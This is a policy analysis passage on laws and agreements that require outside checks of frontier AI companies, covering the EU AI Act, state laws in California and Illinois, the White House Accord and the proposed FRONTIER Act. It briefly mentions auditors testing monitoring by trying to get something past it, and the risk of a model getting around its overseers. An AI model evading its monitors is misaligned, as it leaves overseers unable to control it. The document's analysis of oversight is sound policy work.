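Evaluators often compare themselves with inspectors who work permanently on site in other industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two inspectors at every nuclear plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keeps examiners on site at those with assets above $500 billion.

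Some of OpenAI's terms have precedents in nuclear inspection and bank supervision. Countries must consent to each inspector the International Atomic Energy Agency sends them, partly to protect industrial secrets, and OpenAI has a similar right to approve Transluce's staff. Certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised, and OpenAI's protocols also include cooling-off periods.

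The difference is that US law entitles bank examiners to look into all of a bank's affairs, and a bank cannot dismiss them for asking questions it dislikes. Banks also pay for their own supervision, but the fees are compulsory, so a bank can't withhold them from an examiner who criticises it. This suggests that Anthropic's payments to Accenture would matter less if they were compulsory too.

Bank examiners' reports are confidential, so depositors rarely learn what the examiners found, and the public relies on the regulator to make the bank fix any problems. Embedded AI evaluators can publish at least some of their conclusions, but they cannot make a company act on them.

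## Laws and agreements that require outside checks

Evaluators have so far needed an invitation from AI companies, unlike bank examiners, who can inspect a bank without its permission. This is starting to change. The European Union can already compel a company to let it test a model, Illinois will require annual outside audits from 2028, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. These arrangements differ widely in what the outsiders must find out.

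### Following the rules and being right

A compliance audit checks whether a company followed a set of rules, often ones it wrote itself, and a company can pass one even if its safety claim is false. Suppose a company's framework commits it to run a hacking test on every model and to treat any score below 50% as safe. A new model scores 30%, the right manager signs the form, and the company announces that the model cannot carry out serious attacks. A compliance auditor would find nothing wrong. But if the company's staff gave the model poor tools, it might have scored 70% with better ones, and the announcement would be false. A company can also break its rules by skipping a required test even if its model is harmless.

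Compliance audits are still useful, especially for claims about procedure, which no test of a model can check. Their main weakness is that a company with vague rules can pass more easily.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Who checks | What they have to establish | Never-released models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | The EU's AI Office, or experts it appoints | Whether the company complies, or how serious a risk is | Mostly outside the law |
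| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Evaluators the company appoints | How dangerous the model is | Mostly outside the code |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Nobody from outside | Nothing | Company sends the state summaries of risk |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from January 2028 | An auditor the company hires | Whether the company complied | Covered |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, auditors due by 31 December | An auditor the company hires | Whether safety controls work | Covered in part, through controls on training |
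| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | A licensed verifier for the largest companies, an auditor for all large ones | Whether safeguards are adequate, and whether the company followed its framework | Covered |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives outsiders stronger rights to examine AI models than any other law now in force. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether it complies with the Act, if the company's documents don't settle the matter, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including access to source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. For models on the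 market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office could use these powers to test a safety claim directly, since investigating a risk means finding out what the model does. But the public might not learn the result, because under the Act officials must protect trade secrets and do not have to publish their evaluations.

Checks that are more routine come under the code of practice. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the Act, though Meta declined to in 2025. Appendix 3.5 of the code, quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". These evaluators test the model rather than the paperwork, but the company picks them.

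A company doesn't need outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a model that has already gone through the process. The second is when it searched early and could not find anyone qualified, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The first exception could be a large loophole because it depends on the company's own comparison, and METR came to doubt Anthropic's comparison of Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 after seeing private information.

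The code is better on freedom to publish. Once a model is on the market, signatories must give some independent evaluators free access to it, including a version with few safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules and publish their findings, and can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

But the Act and the code apply to models that a company puts on the EU market. A model that a company uses only for its own research would mostly fall outside them. The Act's preamble could be read to cover an in-house model that is essential to a product the company sells, so it is unclear whether a model like Anthropic's Model 2 is covered.

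### California

California's SB 53 requires companies to disclose information but not to give outsiders access. New York's similar law also relies on disclosure. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the main duties these laws share with the Illinois law are to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish transparency reports, and send state officials assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of critical safety incidents. A company must disclose the extent to which it used outside evaluators, but it is allowed to use none and say so.

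The California and Illinois laws cover only catastrophic risks, meaning those that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Neither law would cover a claim that a model rarely flatters its users, for example.

SB 53 covers models that companies never release. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. But the companies write the summaries themselves, and the public doesn't see them.

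SB 53 comes closest to requiring truth in its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban does not apply to statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This is a fair defence for honest mistakes, but it will be hard to overcome when the claim is as vague as "very unlikely". The law also doesn't appoint anyone to compare a company's public statements with its private evidence. Anthropic was less certain in private than in public about how much AI had sped up its research, and outsiders know this only because METR read both versions.

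Employees are the people most likely to notice a false statement, and SB 53 protects some of them if they report one. The protection covers those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team who notices a false statement might not qualify. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, only California's attorney general can seek civil penalties against a company, but covered employees can sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees.

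### Illinois

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor every year start a year after that. They apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement, but it was removed from the law after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026).

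Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) correctly describes the law as a move from transparency to verification, but the auditor mainly checks that a company complied with the law and its own framework. The company still chooses its own danger thresholds and tests.

Under the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed, the company chooses and pays the auditor. But neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. The Senate's text does not mention interviews with staff or access to the models, so an auditor who wanted either might have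 to argue for it.

Under that text, an auditor could also investigate whether a company's claims about catastrophic risk were materially false. The audit covers compliance with a whole section of the law, which includes a ban on false statements similar to the one in California's law. Most auditors will probably read their job more narrowly, because checking whether a test took place is much easier than showing that its result was wrong.

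Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The company may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit. Under the Senate's text, even the state's attorney general has a right only to the redacted report. This is a serious gap because the attorney general could not tell whether the missing passages mattered, as they did in METR's October review of Anthropic.

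The law covers models that are never released because it defines a frontier model by the computing used to train it. The framework must explain how the company manages risks from internal use, including a model getting around its overseers. But the company must produce a transparency report only when it deploys a model to others. The public might therefore first read about an internal model's risks in a redacted audit. That might not happen until well into 2028 or later, because the law sets a date for companies to start hiring auditors but the Senate's text sets no date for the auditors to finish.

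### The White House Accord

Six companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of protection. A company runs internal controls on its models during training and deployment, and an internal team checks those controls. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports.

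On paper, the outside check is more demanding than the one in Illinois. To establish whether monitoring works, an auditor has to try to get something past it, as METR's researcher did at Anthropic, rather than just read the monitoring policy. But the company chooses the auditor, and the reports go to its own board. Mascellino's account of the terms includes no duty to publish the reports.

On 3 December the signatories, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. The auditors may start work a month before the standards exist. Stan (2026) points out in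 *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, and OpenAI already counts its embedded pilots towards the Accord. Outsiders could check that each company has an auditor by asking for the auditor's name, but they would need to see the auditor's terms and findings to learn anything about safety.

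Trump called the Accord morally binding and said companies should police themselves. The signatories accept that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. For now, a company that misses a deadline faces embarrassment and perhaps the president's disapproval, but the agreement imposes no penalty.

### The undisclosed testing framework

The US government also has a framework for testing models before release, but the public cannot read it. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, a blog post (Goryachev, 2026), reports that officials met Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August to review the resulting framework. The post describes testing up to 30 days before release and a classified threshold for deciding which models qualify. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing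 to release information about the framework.

Secrecy about the terms of government testing is harder to defend than secrecy about particular cyber or weapons tests. If the terms were secret and a company announced that its model had been through government testing, readers would not know what the testers looked for, whether they could have objected, or what happened if they did.

Calling the testing "voluntary" may also understate the pressure on companies. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. An October analysis in Lawfare described the overall arrangement as a licensing system in practice. A company that thinks the government can pull its models from sale has a strong reason to accept testing, even if no law requires it. That gives officials leverage, but it doesn't help the public check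 companies' claims.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would go further than any of these laws in requiring a judgement on safety itself. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed it as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee. OpenAI backs the bill, according to Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026).

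The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require two kinds of check. Every large developer would need an annual audit of whether it follows its own framework. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes the auditor's job as "merely to certify compliance". Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the company's framework, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, including for models it uses only internally.

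The verifier would get access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and its report would have to describe any material limits on that access. It would report at least every six months to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not suppress a bad report. The company would publish a redacted copy. If officials thought the company had removed too much, the Commerce Department could read the full text and decide whether the redactions were justified. This would fix the gap in Illinois. The department could also order another assessment to reproduce a finding.

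Even so, the verifier could approve a company's safeguards while disagreeing with its safety claim. Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a company says the risk from its model is very low, and the verifier thinks the risk is moderate but that the model will cure several diseases. The verifier could decide that the benefits outweigh the risk and approve the safeguards. Readers would need the reasoning in the report as well as the verdict to see the disagreement.

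Companies would also choose their verifier, which might tempt verifiers to be lenient. To counter this, the bill would require the Commerce Department to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the company failed to make. This gives verifiers a good incentive to report problems, which is especially important because the bill would protect them from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. The bill also sensibly requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry, but this might exclude some of the most experienced evaluators, who have taken payment or free computing from the companies.

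The Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to write the rules. Once the first suitable verifier was licensed, the largest developers would have up to a year to hire one.

### Penalties for refusing

Medical journals required authors to share their data, but many didn't, probably because the journals rarely enforced the rule. An AI company could likewise ignore an audit requirement if refusing had only minor consequences.

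The penalties vary widely. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum EU fine would be $300 million. Illinois could fine the same company up to $1 million (0.01% of its revenue) for a first violation, such as failing to hire an auditor, and up to $3 million (0.03%) for each later one. The FRONTIER Act would also allow up to $1 million per violation, but each day would count separately, so a company fined the maximum would reach the EU figure after refusing to comply for 300 days. The Illinois fine alone would hardly worry a large company, but it will probably obey the law anyway because openly breaking it would damage its reputation.

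A company can also comply with an audit and then ignore what the auditor found. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including a duty to fix deficiencies. The Illinois auditor must recommend improvements where a company has fallen short, but the Senate's text does not require the company to respond. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company would have 14 days to tell its verifier what it was doing about each recommendation, and the verifier would then say whether that was enough. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the verifier would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could order the company to stop using the model, even internally.
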